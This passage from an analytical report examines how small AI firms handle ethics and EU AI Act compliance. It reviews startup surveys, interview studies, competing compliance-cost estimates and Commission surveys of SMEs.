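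These buyers were public bodies, and suppliers worried that competitors could read their answers. Firm B's private email might get a franker reply. But Firm B is a shop with one chatbot subscription and a less valuable customer than a city government, so it is more likely to get a link to a brochure.

Suppliers may not know the answers either. Many of the suppliers Kuehnert and colleagues studied had built their product on another company's model and said they could not see its training data. Eight of the nine supplier representatives they interviewed worked at organisations with no more than 50 people. A small buyer can therefore end up asking another small firm, which would have to ask a model developer many times its size.

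The AI Act's duty to give buyers instructions doesn't cover Firm B's chatbot. The duty does apply to recruitment software, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) still describes information gaps where that software runs on another company's model. Online compliance checkers don't fill these gaps. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found only five that cover deployers' duties, and warns that a few questions can't reliably check duties that depend on evidence about data, logs and human oversight.

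Firm B can still test how the chatbot behaves. It could send the same complaint twice, once in polished sentences and once in the broken sentences of a language learner, and compare the replies. This would take about an hour and give the firm a better basis than a guess for its answer on fairness.

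## What AI startups did before any law required it

A startup that builds its own AI has more control than the Norwegian marketplace. It chose its training data and can discard some of it, and it can refuse a customer whose plans it dislikes. In early 2021, researchers at Boston University and New York University asked AI startups around the world whether they had ever taken steps like these for ethical reasons. The European Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act, so the firms had no AI law to comply with, although data-protection law already covered many of them.

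### The survey of early 2021

For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) contacted 3,790 startups between January and March 2021. The largest group came from Crunchbase, a database of young companies and their investors. The Crunchbase firms had raised money, were still in business and had not yet gone public. Founders, chief technology officers and other executives answered for 225 firms, a response rate of 6%.

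On average, the firms were about four years old and had 36 staff. None had more than 250, so nearly all were SMEs by headcount, and about a third had ten staff or fewer. Almost 80% came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

The researchers asked whether each firm had a set of ethical AI principles. Principles are looser than a checklist like ALTAI. They state in general terms what a firm will and won't do, and a startup could quickly copy them from a large company's website. The researchers therefore also asked whether the firm had ever turned down business that conflicted with its principles, stopped using training data that didn't fit them, or dismissed an employee who didn't follow them.

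### How many firms paid for their principles

In the survey, 58% of the startups had AI principles. The paper reports that, because of their principles, 23% had turned down business, 21% had dropped data and 7% had dismissed someone. These three percentages are shares of all 160 firms in the paper's tables, including those without AI principles, which could not have acted on them. The last column below leaves those firms out.

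| Because of its principles, the startup had | Firms | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| dismissed an employee | 10 | 7% | 11% |

The different bases also help reconcile two statements in the paper. The introduction states that many firms with principles had never invoked them in a costly way, while the results section reports that more than half had done so at least once. More than half of 93 is at least 47 firms, which leaves up to 46 that had not, and 46 can fairly be called many. Out of every ten startups, then, roughly four had no principles, three had principles but had never invoked them in a costly way, and three had done so at least once.

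About 75% of startups with more than 50 staff had principles, against 60% of the rest. Both figures are higher than the overall 58%, which is impossible if all three describe the same firms. The size comparison probably omits nine of the 160 firms, since the paper's appendix counts only 58 without principles. With the 93 that had them, that makes 151 firms, 62% of which had principles. On that base, only ten to twenty startups can have had more than 50 staff, and two or three different answers would have closed much of the gap. There was no clear difference in who had principles between startups with ten staff or fewer and all the others.

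Of the three actions, dropping data is the clearest case of principles changing a product. It may also make the product less accurate. *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024) reports that in earlier rounds of the same survey, 83% of startups trained their models on customers' data, and 37% said that training data mattered most to their success.

However, the survey shows only that such things happened, not how much they mattered. It set no time period and collected no amounts, so a startup that once declined a small client counts the same as one that gave up its biggest contract. Nobody checked the answers, and executives have an obvious reason to remember a lost sale as one they turned down on principle. Bessen and colleagues concede that some of these decisions might have happened anyway.

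### Technology partners and data-protection experience

The researchers then compared the startups, allowing for size and location, and found two characteristics that set those with principles apart. One was a data-sharing relationship with a technology firm, which 45% of the startups had. The other was experience with the GDPR, meaning that the startup had created a post, moved resources or deleted data to comply with it. The table gives the differences in percentage points between startups with and without each characteristic.

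| Characteristic | Has principles | Turned down business | Dropped data | Dismissed an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares data with a technology firm | +23 | +23 | +15 | +10 |
| Has GDPR experience | +24 | no clear difference | +18 | no clear difference |

Bessen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the first row. Technology firms may prefer partners with principles because working with them lowers the firms' own legal risk, or they may pass on their norms through their startup programmes. The paper makes no claim about cause, and the pattern could also arise because a startup with more partners and more data has more deals it could refuse and more data it could drop.

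The paper calls these partners "high-technology firms", meaning companies like Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But the startups were asked whether they worked with "other technology firms" to get data, which could include a company of thirty people. In a later sample, 48% of startups had such a relationship, but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. So the finding is mostly about technology partners in general and is weaker evidence that the largest companies shape the ethics of small ones.

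If large partners have this influence, a small supplier may face ethical demands from its customers and cloud providers well before a regulator makes any. Borg and colleagues expected the same to happen with car makers and ALTAI. The survey suggests that a startup without such a partner has less help in deciding what its principles should be, but it doesn't show that the partners' influence moves business toward large firms.

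The GDPR result is easier to explain. Someone a firm has already appointed to handle privacy rules can also write its AI principles, and knows which data are risky to keep. Work done to comply with one law would then help with the next, though a well-organised startup might simply be more likely both to comply with GDPR and to write AI principles.

The working paper's abstract also links having principles to funding from institutional investors, such as venture capital funds, after the first small funding round. But in the paper's tables, startups with such investors were 25 percentage points less likely to have principles. The abstract of the published version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), no longer mentions investors. It keeps the results on data sharing and privacy rules, and adds that startups with a policy were more likely to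 seek expert advice and look for more diverse training data.

None of these characteristics predicts much about an individual firm. The models with data sharing or GDPR experience account for only 3 to 5% of the variation in which firms had principles. The answers were all collected at one time, so they can't show whether the partner or the principles came first.

Another problem is that 94% of the startups didn't answer. The researchers corrected for this with a standard method that estimates how likely each firm was to respond, but the estimate uses only the firm's age and location, so it can't correct for any tendency of founders who cared about ethics to reply more often. This problem may be smaller than it looks, because the ethics questions were numbers 50 to 52 in a long questionnaire about the business, and few people would have opened it because of them.

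### A larger sample with nearly the same answers

*Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021) describes the survey's 2021 round as the third in a yearly series, which reached its sixth round in 2024. In May 2024 Impink presented results from a larger sample in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised a paper on the same sample in *Start-ups and AI ethics*, which is the source of the sample's average staff number below.

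| | Early 2021 | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Startups contacted | 3,790 | 4,593 |
| Startups that answered | 225 | 376 |
| Average staff | 36 | 25 |
| Had ethical AI principles | 58% | 59% |
| Shared data with a technology firm | 45% | 48% |
| Considered diversity when choosing training data | 46% | 45% |
| Sought expert advice on ethics | 35% | 36% |
| Offered training on unconscious bias | 27% | 24% |

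The shares hardly differ, so the 2021 results were probably not due to chance in a small sample. But the response rate was still only 8%, and the same sort of founder may answer every time.

About a third of the startups had sought expert advice, while nearly two thirds had not or didn't know whether they had. A third is more than might be expected, since small firms are usually described as lacking specialists.

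Gilbert + Tobin report that 40% had never invoked their policy in a way that cost them anything. It is unclear from the summary whether this is 40% of all startups or of those with a policy, but the second is much more likely. It would mean that 60% of startups with a policy had invoked it at some cost, which fits the "more than half" in the 2021 paper. If the figure covered all startups, fewer than a third of those with a policy would have done so, and the two papers would contradict each other.

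In the larger sample, having an ethics policy was not linked to raising more funding, but taking action was. Startups that had taken only one step, such as hiring more diverse programmers or consulting an expert, raised little more than the others, while those that had taken three or more steps raised clearly more. The researchers' explanation is that investors learn very little from a policy, because a founder can easily copy one and then ignore it.

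I can't tell from a survey of this kind whether ethics work helps startups raise money or money lets them do more ethics work. The second is just as plausible as the first, because consultants and extra staff cost money, and a startup that expects its next funding round to go well can afford more of them. If ethics work did attract funding, that would be good news for anyone who worries about box-ticking, because it would mean that investors can recognize real effort and pay for it.

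### Time, money and responsibility in small teams

Interviews give a better idea than surveys of why so many startups neither dropped data nor sought advice. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people. Twelve worked at startups and the rest at a small company, two listed companies, a city government and a venture capital fund. Several of the organisations had fewer than 15 staff.

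Nearly all of the startups worried about releasing a biased model, and one interviewee called it the biggest business concern for companies that use machine learning. Yet none of the startups had an effective way to evaluate fairness.

A pet-care startup trained its model on videos of dogs, and retraining it on new videos could lower its performance without warning. Large technology companies deal with this by training a model several times and keeping the best version, which the startup could not afford. It therefore added more varied data only when users' needs forced it to, which kept the product stable but meant that any bias in the model would last longer.

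The same startup kept a full record of its models and data, which would help it answer ALTAI's questions on tracing how a system was built. It could afford the storage only because Google's cloud service had given it free credits. Here a large partner affected a startup's practices through material support rather than by spreading norms, and that influence ends when the credits run out.

Teams were also short of time. A language-learning startup thought it was "too early" to keep versions of its models and data. Elsewhere, people passed on what they knew about the data in conversation, and only the city government took care to write it down. Some teams put off collecting more diverse data because investors wanted to see high accuracy.

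On responsibility, five interviewees relied on a person at the end of the process who could overrule the model or stop using it. Hopkins and Booth find this troubling, because people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. Firm A could also rely on human review for its ranking software, because a recruiter always makes the final choice. One healthcare startup considered its errors low-risk because a bad result might mean a $300 procedure instead of one for $50 or $60, although the extra cost may matter to the patient who gets the bill.

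The interviews also cast some doubt on the survey's GDPR result. In the survey, 63% of startups counted as having GDPR experience, but eight interviewees said that privacy law had not substantially changed their work. Deleting some data once was enough to count, so that figure probably includes many firms that the law had barely affected.

Developers in Finland took a similar view of responsibility. Researchers interviewed eight people on three healthcare AI projects that worked like startups, with little time, few resources and a prototype to deliver. The developers felt responsible for fixing bugs and meeting deadlines. When asked about possible harm, they could think of examples, but their teams had not discussed harm during the work, and some developers thought the issue didn't apply to a prototype. One team was building a test that could affect the diagnosis of memory illness, and thought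 it enough to point out that the system only advises doctors.

Leaving ethics until later can be expensive because prototypes tend to shape the finished product. Two of the three teams had also built on existing AI components that they did not fully understand, a milder form of the Norwegian marketplace's problem. But all three documented their code and decisions as ordinary good practice, not for ethical reasons, and so could have answered some of ALTAI's accountability questions without extra work.

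Some founders would rather not have a formal process. One startup interviewee in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summed up the firm's ethical guidance as "don't be assholes" and suspected that Google had ethics groups mainly to look like a nice company. A startup with that attitude is unlikely to copy a large company's principles, whatever the survey average.

### Small firms in the studies of 2025 and 2026

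Practice has become more organised since these interviews, at least in the firms that researchers usually study. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. In the early studies, a few enthusiasts tested for bias when they found the time. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated responsible AI jobs, regular fairness tests and documentation that counts toward some employees' performance targets.

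Startups seem to have benefited less. Deng and colleagues conclude that these firms find it harder than large technology companies to get organisational support for this work, because the pressure to survive leaves little room for it. At least two of the six studies they cite for this are from 2021 and 2022, so we can't tell from the review whether the gap has narrowed. Deng and colleagues describe how a startup should divide responsibility for the work as "an open question".

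Larger firms often lack money and time too. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and in several, practitioners feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking as a result.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, separates low-resource steps that one person can take from high-resource steps that need the organisation's support. Training courses, bias tests, audits and attempts to make a system behave badly are all high-resource steps. Principles were associated with all eight practices in the study, and organisations that had published principles were far more likely to train their staff.

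A founder can turn down a client or delete a dataset in one meeting, whereas an audit takes people and a budget. The actions that Bessen and colleagues counted in their startup survey meant losing sales or accuracy, but they needed no specialists. Most of the AI Act's demands on Firm A take both specialists and a budget, so a startup's willingness to refuse business in 2021 is a poor guide to how well it would cope with them.

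Two recent studies allow a rough comparison by firm size. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, including developers, managers, testers and researchers. In written comments, those in government or mid-sized companies described firmer ethical frameworks than those in smaller or less structured organisations, though individuals may not know everything their employer does. This fits the 2021 survey, in which startups with more than 50 staff were more likely to have principles.

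McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers already used AI in their core business. Only two worked at firms with fewer than 500 staff. One was an executive at a software company with 10 to 50 employees, and the other was a business development specialist at a firm with 50 to 500, which may be too big to be an SME. Both said that a lack of time or resources held back testing for bias and that systematic bias testing was missing. Of the 13 people at larger firms, four raised the first point and four raised the second.

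Two people can't represent all small firms, and larger companies had the problem too, but startups made the same complaint to Hopkins and Booth four years earlier. The executive at the smallest firm also complained of departments that don't communicate and of unclear responsibility, as many people at large companies did, so having few employees evidently doesn't make clear who is supposed to do the work.

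## Estimates of what the AI Act costs a small provider

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it, document it and set up a quality management system before the first sale. Estimates of what this costs a small firm range from under €30,000 to €600,000, and one estimate for the whole European economy is €31 billion.

Most of these figures go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the European Commission while it was preparing the law. The team finished in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the Act, so they based their estimates on the five requirements in an earlier policy paper, not the Act's seven.

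### The cost of one model system

The team used the Standard Cost Model, which many governments use to estimate the cost of new rules from the working time they require. For each requirement, they listed the tasks a firm would have to do, such as reading up on the rule, checking data and holding meetings. They graded each task as easy, moderate or complex and looked up the minutes for it in a table the German government uses. They then multiplied the minutes by an hourly wage of €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector, and added the costs of staff and purchases.

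They did this for a model system that costs €170,000 to develop. The table shows the result, with the working time converted into hours.

| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
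| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total compliance cost is 17% of the model system's development cost. Most of the extra €18,300 pays for a fifth of an employee's working year, and €5,000 of it pays for security tests. A system that costs twice as much to develop counts as two model systems, so its compliance costs double.

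The assumed wage is probably too low. Business representatives said so at workshops run by Renda and colleagues, who replied that these critics came from richer EU countries. If the wage were doubled to €64 an hour and the extra staff also cost twice as much, the total would be about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

They also left out legal advice, because its cost varies widely between firms. Many companies told the team that they would need outside lawyers for every part of the work, and hourly fees ranged from €250 to €1,600. Firm A, the twelve-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants, has no lawyer. Forty hours of advice would cost it between €10,000 and €64,000, and the higher figure is more than twice the estimate for all five requirements.

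Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, but they multiply it by the value of AI developed in a year, which in effect counts the cost once per system. A firm that sells and updates the same product for years would probably have to pay part of it again.

### What firms already do

A sensible firm would test its product even without the law, so not all of the €29,277 is a cost of the law. The team therefore subtracted the cost of "business as usual". They assumed that firms in the IT industry already did half of the required work and that other industries did less, depending on how much they rely on data. They also assumed that the other industries would narrow the gap by 2025, but that only two would close it. This raises the average deduction from about 9% to 36% and lowers the cost to €18,629, or 11% of the development cost. For an IT firm, the cost would be about €14,600.

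The idea is reasonable, but the 50% ceiling and the speed of catching up are assumptions, because nobody measured the savings. The discount depends on a firm's industry, not its size, so Firm A gets the same 50% as a software company with thousands of employees. Interviews with startups at about the same time give reason to doubt that small firms save this much. None of those startups had an effective way to evaluate fairness, and a firm that has never tested for bias can't subtract the cost of doing so.

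### A quality management system from scratch

The team estimated the cost of two ways for a firm to prove that its system meets the requirements. In the first, an outside inspection body examines one product, which would cost €16,800 to €23,000. However, experts from the medical device industry told the team that inspection bodies seldom if ever examine software this way, because they can't test it exhaustively and fear liability for defects they miss. In the second, the firm sets up a quality management system, which the AI Act later required of all high-risk providers.

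The figures come mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described a 100-employee company that brings a single medical device to market and has no such system yet.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 |
| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 |
| Staff training and documents about the system | €4,800 |
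| Documents about the product | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of the product documents | €3,000–7,500 |
| Total before the first sale | €193,000–330,050 |

After setting up a quality management system, a company pays €71,400 a year, which covers a €9,000 audit and the salary of one full-time employee who looks after the system. A company upgrading an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at the start.

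The team presented these numbers at a workshop, where six of the 11 people who answered a short survey thought them the most realistic. That is little evidence for figures that have shaped five years of debate. The figures also describe medical devices, which have stricter rules than most software. The table omits the cost of changing the product, although the security work and the new procedures might lead to changes.

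### Where the €319,000 comes from

Industry groups usually quote a different range, €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 staff. It is the same estimate, scaled down. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most items is a fixed cost that any firm must pay, and that the other half grows with the number of employees. They treated the yearly audit and the full-time employee as entirely fixed. The formula is:

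Total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (number of staff ÷ 100)

The fixed cost ranges from €167,100 to €235,625 and the variable cost from €97,300 to €165,825. For a provider with 50 staff, the fixed cost plus half of the variable cost comes to between about €216,000 and €319,000. These totals cover one product in its first year, including upkeep.

Others have repeated these figures without some of the details. A November 2023 industry statement published by DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a European trade association for technology companies, put the cost for a firm of 50 at "well over €300,000". That is only the top of the range, and "well over" slightly exaggerates it. A later statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026), gives €319,000 as the initial cost for an SME and adds up to €150,000 for each following year. The €319,000 already includes the first year's upkeep, and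 the yearly figure is about twice the €71,400 in the 2021 study. Both statements attribute the €300,000 figure to the Commission, although the study carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views.

Under the same formula, Firm A, with 12 staff, would pay between €179,000 and €256,000 in the first year. More than 90% of that is the fixed cost, which does not depend on the number of staff. Firm A's result depends heavily on the team's assumption of an even split between fixed and variable costs.

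### Thirty-one billion euros

Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (July 2021) estimated that the proposed law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a typical SME with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. According to a summary on ITIF's *Benjamin Mueller* page, this would reduce such a firm's profits by 40%.

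CEPS objected in September 2021 in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. It suspected that Mueller had multiplied the 17% by all expected AI investment in Europe. The arithmetic supports this, since the higher of the study's two market forecasts totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion.

However, the requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and the 17% applies only to firms that do none of the work already. The study assumed that 10% of AI would be high-risk. The table shows how the five-year total changes under different assumptions.

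| Assumption | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI is high-risk, and firms do none of the work already | €31.3 billion |
| 35% is high-risk, and firms do none of the work already | €11.0 billion |
| 10% is high-risk, and firms do none of the work already | €3.1 billion |
| 10% is high-risk, and firms do some of the work already | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the lower market forecast | €1.0 billion |

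I included 35% because Mueller defended his figure by telling Tech Monitor that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed. He had added up whole sectors, such as education, health and finance. CEPS pointed out that the proposal covered particular uses within a sector, such as education systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Even at 35%, Mueller's own method would give €11 billion.

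His objection to the 10% figure, which he called arbitrary, was stronger. Renda and colleagues themselves write that the real share is unknown, and the Commission expected it to be between 5% and 15%. Their €2.4 billion estimate also leaves out certification. Adding outside examination of each product brings the total to €4.4 billion, which still excludes any new quality management systems.

The dispute over existing practice was partly political. When a Commission spokesperson said that normal companies have to make their products robust and accurate anyway, Mueller replied that this undermined the case for the law. The spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both can be right, since a law may cost careful firms little and still be needed for the others.

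### Four hundred thousand euros for one firm

CEPS should have answered the €400,000 figure more carefully. It guessed that Mueller had added the highest set-up cost, about €330,000, to the yearly €71,400, and criticised the Center for recompiling numbers in a misleading way. But Renda and colleagues do the same sum in their study, and get a first-year cost of €401,450 for a firm with 100 staff and no quality management system.

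Mueller's main mistake was applying this figure to a small business, which Tech Monitor reports he took to mean one with up to 50 staff or €10 million in turnover. The study's maximum for a firm with 50 staff is €319,000. His 40% fall in profits also implies that the firm earns €1 million a year, which is a 10% margin on a turnover of €10 million and equals Firm A's entire revenue.

The Commission replied that few firms would pay such sums. An official told Tech Monitor that a firm starting from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case", as most companies concerned were already subject to product safety law and had a quality management system. Commission staff also said that including the cost would be misleading, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

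This is plausible for a maker of medical devices or lifts. It doesn't fit Firm A, which has never come under product safety law. Renda and colleagues also expected SMEs to be less likely than large firms to have a quality management system. The exception the official had in mind therefore covers Firm A and probably many other small software firms whose products the Act counts as high-risk because of their use.

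Mueller replied that if most established companies already have these systems, the cost falls on newcomers and protects the companies already in the market. Renda and colleagues partly agree. They write that the upfront cost could be a barrier to entry for SMEs, while firms that have already invested would still have a reason to develop new products. But they say the negative effect should not be overstated.

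Haataja and Bryson also criticise the Commission's analysis in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, but they do not side with the Center. They comment on its objections and call it a "high-profile US lobbyist". The €31 billion figure is still in use four years after CEPS showed how to arrive at it. It appears in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece that cites documents from September 2025.

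### One firm, four totals

Cost estimates for a single company depend just as much on the method. In *The AI Act*, published by the consultancy Intellera in 2022, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues calculated compliance costs in four ways for a hypothetical medium-sized AI provider with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and €23.2 million in revenue.

| Method | Cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
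|---|---|---|---|
| 17% of all revenue, plus one certificate | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
| 17% of spending on AI development, plus one certificate | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| Software subscriptions and the compliance tasks themselves | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from EU-funded centres | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

The first method applies the 2021 study literally. Renda and colleagues assumed that developers only break even, so the price of AI equals its development cost. The firm's whole revenue then counts as AI development, and €23 million buys about 135 model systems at €170,000 each. Multiplying that number by €29,277 and adding €16,800 for one certificate gives €3.98 million. This can't be right for any real company, because the firm would need 70 people for compliance when it has only 50 developers.

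Pellegrino and colleagues explain that a software company's revenue also pays for sales, customer support and other services, which have little to do with compliance. The €170,000 figure comes from two websites that list what customers pay for AI, which differs from what a company spends to develop software it sells to many customers.

The second method therefore counts only the firm's spending on AI development, which is 15% of revenue, or about 20 model systems. This lowers the estimated cost to €610,947. Both of these methods treat all of the firm's AI as high-risk and leave out the cost of a new quality management system. They also include only one certificate, although the 2021 study priced certification for each model system. Including 20 certificates at €16,800 each would raise the second estimate to over €900,000.

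For the third method, Pellegrino and colleagues added up the cost of the software a firm would subscribe to and the tasks it would have to carry out, instead of using the 17% rule. They arrived at about half the previous total. Under the 17% rule, a firm that spends twice as much on development also pays twice as much for compliance. In practice, a firm can use the same tools, templates and trained staff for several products, so I find the third method the most believable of the four. It is still a model, and although Pellegrino and colleagues tested their approach with several SMEs, they ask for further research to check it against real costs. They also left out risk management, which the Act requires, to keep their results comparable with the 2021 study.

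The last method assumes that the firm gets legal, technical and management services from European Digital Innovation Hubs (EU-supported centres that help companies adopt new technology) and from shared testing facilities. This cuts the cost by about €72,000, or a quarter. The saving depends on the quality of the service, and a firm with no suitable centre nearby would still face the full €301,200.

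### The same cost at two sizes

The 17% rule puts the same proportional burden on every firm, but the quality management system does not. The table shows the 2021 study's costs as a share of one year's revenue for Firm A and Intellera's firm. Every row after the first uses the study's formula for staff numbers. Renda and colleagues applied the formula only up to 100 employees, so the results for Intellera's firm in those rows are extrapolations.

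| Estimate | Firm A (12 staff, €1 million) | Intellera's firm (150 staff, €23.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost of €193,000–330,050 for both | 19–33% | 0.8–1.4% |
| First-year cost, adjusted for staff numbers | 18–26% | 1.3–2.1% |
| The same, without outside audits and reviews | 13–19% | 0.9–1.5% |
| The same, also without the full-time employee | 7–13% | 0.7–1.2% |

In the first row, the simplest comparison, Firm A's share is 23 times as large. This overstates the difference, because a firm of 150 people has more staff to train and more procedures to write down than a firm of 12. The second row adjusts for this.

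The third row is closer to the final Act because providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so Firm A does not have to pay for the outside audits that Cobbaert included. The last row leaves out the full-time employee because a firm of 12 is unlikely to hire someone only to maintain procedures. Someone, probably a founder, would still have to do that work, and the estimate includes no cost for their time.

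Even with the most favourable assumptions, Firm A still pays about ten times as large a share of its revenue as Intellera's firm. Its share of 7 to 13% might equal its entire profit in a normal year. The five requirements in the 2021 study would take only 2.9% of its revenue if its software cost €170,000 to develop. So most of the burden on the smallest firms comes from the one part of the estimate that barely shrinks with firm size.

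Having only one product makes the comparison worse for Firm A. Once a company has a quality management system, certifying another product costs relatively little, so a large provider with ten high-risk products still pays for only one system.

Some companies told the 2021 team that they might stay out of regulated AI to avoid the cost. Others proposed shared platforms where SMEs could split the cost of a quality management system, or subsidised testing like Singapore's. Because the law did not yet exist, their answers show that firms saw the problem, but not how many have since dropped a product or lost customers to a larger competitor.

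### Newer figures and what firms have really spent

The largest and newest estimate in circulation comes from a 2026 letter by DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories. They write that initial costs, including certification and staff, come to €600,000, which would take 30 to 40% of an SME's profits. Those percentages imply yearly profits of €1.5 million to €2 million, more than Firm A's revenue.

In a footnote, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) traces the €600,000 to *European AI Standards*, a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute. The study is about the technical standards that providers can follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements. According to the footnote, the estimate covers compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, outside certification at more than €200,000, and 10 to 20% of managers' time.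 If Firm A has two managers, their share would total one to two working days a week.

The Parliament Magazine cites three costs from the same study: €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. They add up to about €600,000, which probably explains the letter's total. If so, the total mixes yearly costs with a one-off payment, so it would be wrong to call it an initial cost. It may also count staff twice if their pay is already part of operations.

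Certification, a third of the total, also does not apply to providers that check their own product, as Firm A does. The German figures are not typical of a small provider, but they could be realistic for a company that makes medical devices and needs an outside inspection body. In that case, the 2021 estimate of €68,100 to €105,150 for audits and reviews would be too low.

DIGITALEUROPE says in a footnote that the higher estimate reflects "real-world costs" that the 2021 figures missed. Firms may well have told the German researchers what they were paying for preparation, or what similar certificates had cost under other laws. They can't have reported the full cost of complying with the high-risk rules, because those rules did not yet apply in March 2025.

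No small provider seems to have published what it spent on the AI Act's high-risk requirements in 2025 or 2026, and the Digital Omnibus on AI has since given firms more time to comply. The savings that the Commission calculated in 2025 for that relief are also estimates. Every amount in euros in this section is therefore a forecast, and most came from either the Commission, which had an interest in the law looking affordable, or industry groups, which had an interest in it looking expensive.

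## What small firms report in surveys

The cost estimates for the AI Act come mostly from models and interest groups. Since 2023 the Commission, a German regulator and several trade bodies have also surveyed firms about AI and its rules. They asked more about firms' worries than about what they had done, and small firms often make up only part of the sample.

### Forty-three volunteers

Under the AI Pact, companies pledge to meet some of the AI Act's requirements before the law obliges them to. In September 2025 the European Commission surveyed these companies about the cost of early compliance. The results appear in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the background paper for the proposal that became the Digital Omnibus on AI.

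The survey ran from 16 to 30 September. The questions were multiple choice, and each company chose which sections to answer. The paper reports 44 responses, but its percentages by company size only fit a total of 43: 11 companies with fewer than 10 staff, 11 with 10 to 249, and 21 with more than 750. Apparently no company with 250 to 749 staff replied, although the proposal was meant to extend relief to firms of that size. The Commission gives no response rate.

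Some companies skipped sections, so the number of answers varies by question. For each question, the table gives the smallest number of companies consistent with the published decimals.

| Answer | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| One central platform for guidance and tools would help most | 72% | 31 of 43 |
| Unclear requirements and missing guidance are a challenge | 75% | 30 of 40 |
| Delays to technical standards are a challenge | 52.5% | 21 of 40 |
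| Uncertainty about the duty to train staff caused extra costs | 54% | 20 of 37 |
| The training duty adds up to €10,000 a year | 36% | 13 of 36 |
| Without harmonised standards, compliance would cost at least 80% more | 20% | 3 of 15 |

The training duty comes from Article 4, which from February 2025 required every provider and deployer to ensure its staff knew enough about AI. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a firm that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The percentages on their cost would also fit 30 companies, so the last row represents three companies, or six at most. Another 40% of those who answered that question gave no figure. The Commission still used these answers to estimate savings.

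Three quarters of the companies surveyed found the requirements unclear, even though they were keen to comply and half of them were large. The published results don't separate small companies from large ones, so they can't show whether the 11 smallest had different problems from the 21 largest. The companies had also volunteered twice, for the Pact and then for the survey, and few firms of twelve people have time for both.

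### A panel of very small firms

The Commission surveyed smaller firms through an SME panel, which the Enterprise Europe Network, a support network for small businesses, ran from 4 September to 16 October 2025. The panel covered several digital laws and received 106 responses. Of the 94 respondents who gave their size, 54 had fewer than ten staff, 21 had 10 to 49, and 16 had 50 to 249. The other three had more than 750, so they were not SMEs. About a third of the firms were Greek, 19% were Polish and 19% were Spanish.

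On AI, the Commission asked which difficulties firms had met with the Act:

- 30% named uncertainty about its scope and about which rules apply
- 18% named access to standards, guidance or other tools
- 13% did not know which authority was responsible
- 12% named a lack of resources
- 8% named bureaucracy or duplicated requirements

The panel's 30% is probably not directly comparable with the 75% of AI Pact companies that complained of unclear requirements. The Pact companies could choose several answers, since their shares add up to more than 100%, while the panel's shares add up to 81%, which suggests that each firm gave one answer. The rankings are a better guide than the percentages, and uncertainty about the law came first in both groups. Resources came only fourth on the panel, although more than half of its members had fewer than ten staff.

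The panel also said templates and toolkits would reduce the burden most (33%), followed by a contact point for free compliance advice (27%), staff training (23%) and more guidance documents (12%). This makes sense for a firm of twelve, because a template shortens the work while a guidance document adds to the reading. The central platform that the Pact companies wanted is most useful to a firm with someone who has time to search it.

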